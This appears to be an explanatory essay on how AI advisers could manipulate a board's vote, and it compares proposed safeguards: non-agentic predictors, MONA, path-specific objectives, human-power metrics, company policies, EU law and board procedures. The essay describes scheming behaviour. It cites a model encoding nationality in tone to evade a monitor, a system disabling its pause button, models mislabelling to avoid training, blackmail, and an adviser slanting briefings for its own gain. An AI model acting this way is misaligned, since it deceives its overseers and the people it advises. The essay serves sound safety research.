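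One example shows what consequence-invariance rules out in a predictor. A marker moves left or right along a line, and the predictor's forecasts affect which way it goes. The prior information is the same for left and right. If an invariant predictor pushes the marker from +3 towards +5, it must push just as hard from −3 towards −5, so it cannot bring the marker to +5 from every starting point. It could still hold the marker at zero, which stays the same when left and right are swapped. A boardroom lacks this symmetry because the chief executive and the operations chief have different histories, so the condition may protect a board much less.

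Training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove, under stated assumptions, that

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that fit the training objective about equally well, before training favours any of them. C is the most that training could multiply that share. With invented values of one in a million for R and 10 for C, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 100,000. R should be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated false answers, which random errors almost never produce.

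This reasoning applies better to a takeover of a country than to a vote by nine directors. Bengio and colleagues limit their result to harms that would hardly ever happen by chance. The freight company's chief executive could lose the vote even without a slanted briefing, and a single slanted briefing makes that loss much more likely. The result therefore offers little reassurance about small influences on close votes.

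The design must also handle forecasts that come true because someone announced them. The bank's chance of a run could be 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on which forecast is announced, and separate code would choose among these forecasts by rules that people can inspect. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes that the system report a set of values instead of one. Directors would then learn that the outcome depends on what they expect, but they would have no single number to plan with.

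*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests that, for sensitive subjects such as elections, a second copy of the system check whether a forecast would influence the outcome, and withhold the forecast if so. A board that asked about its own vote might rarely get an answer. Withholding the forecast can also influence the vote, because directors who know the rule can infer that the forecast would have affected it.

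A more serious gap is that people can misuse an honest predictor. The operations chief could ask which opening would make a removal most likely, and the system would give her its best estimate. Bengio and colleagues' safety argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse or agents that developers build on top of the predictor. *From AGI to ASI* predicts that economic pressure will push developers towards such agents.

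No one yet knows whether the training would work. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) points out that if it failed and the system had bad aims, confining the system to answering questions would offer little safety. Bengio and colleagues concede that consequence-invariance is hard to certify from a system's answers. They specify what the rewriting of text must achieve but don't give a finished algorithm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) mentions proposed experiments but no results. Money is less of a problem, since LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany had promised up to CAD $300 million. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first products in 2027, and the system will first be used to block harmful actions by other AI systems.

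### Rewarding only steps that a person approves

Another approach is to let systems act but try to keep them from learning long schemes. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and reward, and a reward at the end also strengthens the early steps that led to it. An AI adviser trained on a year of ratings could learn to flatter a director in spring so that she trusts a slanted briefing in autumn.

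With the method called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", the system learns to maximise only

reward for this step = immediate result + approval.

The approver judges how useful the step is likely to be without seeing its results. If the system flatters someone in spring, its reward depends only on how useful the approver expects the flattery to be.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested this in three settings, one of which resembles a slanted briefing. A language model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided on each loan from its own summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described the same finances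 more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. Under MONA, nationality did not affect the decisions.

The protection disappeared when approval depended on results. When the researchers had a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and scored the summary by the outcome, the hidden signals came back. A board would make the same mistake if it rated its adviser's briefings by how well the resulting votes turned out.

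MONA does not help against tricks that take only one step, such as opening a briefing with the late deliveries. The system also still has an incentive to mislead whoever approves its work. If that person is the operations chief, she may approve the slant knowingly. A system trained this way also won't learn good strategies that its approver fails to understand. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for today's systems, for which they think better monitoring is enough.

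### Giving no credit for changing people's minds

Designers could instead let a system plan ahead but remove the reward for getting results by changing people's beliefs. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls part of the world "delicate" if it is easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for, such as a person's political views. Its method scores each action as if the delicate part had developed as it would under a default action.

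In the simplest test, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. An agent with the new objective takes the long path, because it scores the short one as if the person were still in the way. If the person falls into the river by accident, this agent takes the short path.

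At the freight company, the method would score each briefing as if the directors had the opinion of the chief executive that a standard briefing would have given them. The adviser's ten-point gain comes entirely through the directors' votes, so it would fall to zero.

This method is hard to apply to briefings because they are supposed to change what directors believe. The developer would have to credit the system for teaching directors about the cash balance but not for changing their view of the chief executive, even though the first leads to the second. Someone must also choose the default briefing. Beyond a single step, the developer cannot measure what would have happened under the default by experiment alone, and would also need a simulation or further assumptions.

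A system can also change people without any incentive to do so. In a simulated recommendation service, the method slowed but did not stop the drift in users' interests, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw.

### Rewarding human power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, would give the system a goal that conflicts with taking power from people. This targets the third premise, since a new leader who weakened the directors would then be worth less to the system. They measure a person's power in bits as

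W = log₂(sum of V² over all goals the person might have),

where V is the chance that the person could achieve a goal. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different possible results, has log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits, because squaring the chances favours reliable choices.

Each person then adds a penalty of 2 to the power −W, where W is that person's power in bits. Taking away someone's last yes-or-no choice raises their penalty from 0.5 to 1. Giving more power to a person who already has at least 1 bit can lower the total by at most 0.5, so concentrating power in the operations chief could never outweigh the loss of someone else's last choice.

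The evidence so far is one small simulation. In all five training runs, a robot that did not know a person's goal fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved out of the way. Heitzig and Potham's theoretical analysis of such a system also has some worrying results. The system might give people false beliefs about how others will behave if the truth would leave them less able to reach their goals. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for the gap between what people expect of each other and what others actually do. The system might also disable its own pause button if it considered itself very useful to people.

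That would discourage the adviser from telling each director that the others have given up on the chief executive. It seems less useful against a slanted briefing, because the measure counts every goal a director could reach, whether or not she has that goal. A briefing could therefore change what she wants without reducing her measured power.

### What AI companies promise

Company rules already apply to models that people use. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets capability thresholds that call for extra precautions. A model reaches this threshold if people could misuse it to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. The rule addresses the fourth premise, the means of influencing people. Google used results from the studies by Akbulut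 and colleagues when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro and judged it to be below the threshold.

Such studies measure only small effects because researchers cannot ethically cause volunteers serious harm, so the company has to guess how the results would apply to large effects. The threshold is also too high to protect a freight company, because replacing its chief executive would hardly count as severe, large-scale harm.

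OpenAI moved in the opposite direction. Its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories. The April 2025 version removed that category and reserved tracking for severe harms, on the order of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It left persuasion to OpenAI's rules for model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. One argument for the change is that most measured shifts in opinion are modest and fade. But without a threshold, no test result on persuasion would require the company to hold a model back.

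Companies also write rules for their models that cover both the system's own aims and the user's. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude forbids Claude to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. In less extreme cases, Claude is supposed to weigh fairness, accountability and openness. The constitution also treats influence that Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing as a warning sign, which would apply to a briefing that an AI adviser slanted to widen its own role. The late 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rule out using models for large-scale manipulation or to erode participation in civic life. They also tell models not to pursue aims of their own, such as avoiding shutdown or accumulating resources.

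Documents that set out how a company's models should behave can work. Training on descriptions of Claude's intended character, for example, reduced its rate of blackmail. But they don't work reliably. In 2026, Claude models still gave false labels when accurate ones would have trained a model to stop refusing requests. The strictest rules also cover only control of whole societies, which leaves the model to use its own judgement about smaller cases such as a board vote. And a company that writes its own rules can relax them, as OpenAI did with its rules on persuasion.

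### European law

The European Union's AI Act binds companies regardless of their own commitments. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that distort people's decisions through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or by exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban applies whether distortion is the objective or only the effect, so a regulator need not prove that it was the system's objective.

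However, the ban applies only to practices that cause, or are likely to cause, "significant harm". Akbulut and colleagues distinguish harmful outcomes from harm in the process, because undermining someone's reasoning wrongs them even if the attempt fails. Article 5 deals mainly with outcomes. If a slanted briefing led the freight company to appoint a better chief executive, the directors would have lost some of their say, but a regulator might find no harm to punish, though the dismissed chief executive could argue that losing her job was significant harm.

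She would then have to show that the board would not otherwise have made the same decision. Suppose that slanted briefings raise the chance of removal from 25% to 45% and never prevent one. Of every 45 dismissals that follow such briefings, the slant caused 20, or 44%. Any one dismissal would therefore, more likely than not, have happened anyway. A regulator with records from hundreds of boards could demonstrate an effect that no single chief executive could.

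The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more relevant to the freight company's problem. Developers who sign this voluntary code agree to assess and reduce several large-scale risks from their most powerful models, including harmful manipulation. The code mentions high-stakes decision-makers as possible targets. Akbulut and colleagues say that it too defines manipulation mainly by its outcomes. They argue that developers should also measure attempts at manipulation, which are observable before a model's release, and that small harms to individuals might add up to a large harm to society.

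A law against attempts would close part of the gap, but regulators would struggle to apply it to true statements arranged to persuade. Regulators who count attempts could also punish clumsy systems and miss effective ones, because the number of attempts does not reliably predict success.

### What the board can do for itself

The freight company's board could start with the adviser's motive. If the whole board decides which powers the adviser gets, the gap between its chances of a wider role under the two candidates might shrink from 50 percentage points to ten, because a new chief executive could still argue for one. The adviser's gain from slanting its briefing would then fall from ten points to

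(0.45 − 0.25) × 0.10 = 0.02,

or two points. This rule would do little about the operations chief, who wants the job for her own reasons.

Using several advisers weakens the fourth and fifth premises, because each has less influence and directors can compare them. Suppose the board uses three, and each has a 10% chance of being slanted. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least two are slanted is 2.8%. If all three run on the same model and so share any slant, it is 10%. If half of each adviser's risk comes from a shared cause, such as similar training data, it is about 5.8%. Buying from three developers therefore helps, but less than it would if their risks were independent. Honest advisers also disagree about politics and people, so a disagreement is a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove that one of them is slanted.

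A complete record of what each director read, asked and was told undermines the fifth premise. If the directors can read one another's briefings, the adviser cannot give them different accounts without risking discovery. An independent director could also rerun an old briefing with one fact changed, such as whether the operations chief would widen the adviser's role. A few hundred reruns could reveal a substantial slant, and the model might be less likely to recognize a test based on real company records than one based on an invented scenario. The record is useless if nobody examines it or if the company does not keep the same version of the model. It may also make directors reluctant to ask frank questions.

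Disclosure would tell everyone involved, including the chief executive, which advice came from an AI system, who had instructed it and what it stood to gain. A warning alone would probably not be enough, because chatbots shifted American voters' preferences even though the voters knew the chatbots would try to persuade them. Disclosure helps more by letting other people answer the advice, as the chief executive could by pointing to the cash balance herself.

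The board could require a second vote a month after any decision to dismiss. In the British experiments, about 40% of the change in opinion remained after a month. The slanted briefing raised each undecided director's chance of voting for removal from 50% to 67%. If 40% of that shift remains, each director's chance is about 57% at the second vote, and the chance that both undecided directors vote for removal is about 32%. The delay works only if the adviser stops briefing them on the matter, since weekly conversations could strengthen the effect.

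The table shows the same calculation for each protection, assuming that directors give three advisers equal weight and that the other two leave the directors undecided.

| Protection | Adviser's gain from a slanted briefing |
|---|---|
| None | 10 points |
| A second vote after a month | About 4 points |
| Two honest advisers alongside it | About 3 points |
| The board decides the adviser's role | 2 points |
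| All three protections | About 0.2 points |

The inputs are invented or taken from volunteers, so the exact figures mean little. The combined result is so small because the protections act on different parts of the calculation. Their effects would also compound in practice, unless one weakness, such as a chair who was helping the operations chief, defeated several protections at once.

Delay has the clearest drawback, because a dishonest chief executive could use the month to destroy evidence or threaten witnesses. OpenAI's directors acted secretly because they feared what Altman would do if warned. A board could suspend its chief executive at once if it suspects fraud and confirm the dismissal later. This exception would give the adviser a reason to exaggerate the emergency, so an outside lawyer should decide whether it applies.

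### The cost of going without forecasts

A board could avoid most of these complications by refusing AI forecasts about its leadership. What that costs depends on how much the forecasts help. Suppose that the directors make the right decision 60% of the time without them, 70% with honest ones and 40% with slanted ones. If s is the chance that the forecasts are slanted, using them is better as long as

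0.70 − 0.30s > 0.60,

which means that s is below about 33%. If honest forecasts only raise the directors' success rate to 62%, the limit falls to about 9%.

The second case seems to fit decisions about a chief executive better. The effects that FutureSearch forecast were small and uncertain, and nobody can check them fully. Forecasts of cash, orders and late deliveries are probably worth more, and the company can check them within months. The board could reasonably keep those and do without forecasts of the effects of replacing its chief executive, at least until someone has measured how accurate such forecasts are.

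This would not remove the risk, because the adviser could still slant its ordinary reports. The calculation also leaves out the value directors place on making the decision themselves, and the chance that one faulty model misleads thousands of boards in the same direction. A ban would also be hard to enforce, because a director who cannot ask the company's adviser about the chief executive can ask a chatbot on her own phone, and the board would have no record of the answer.
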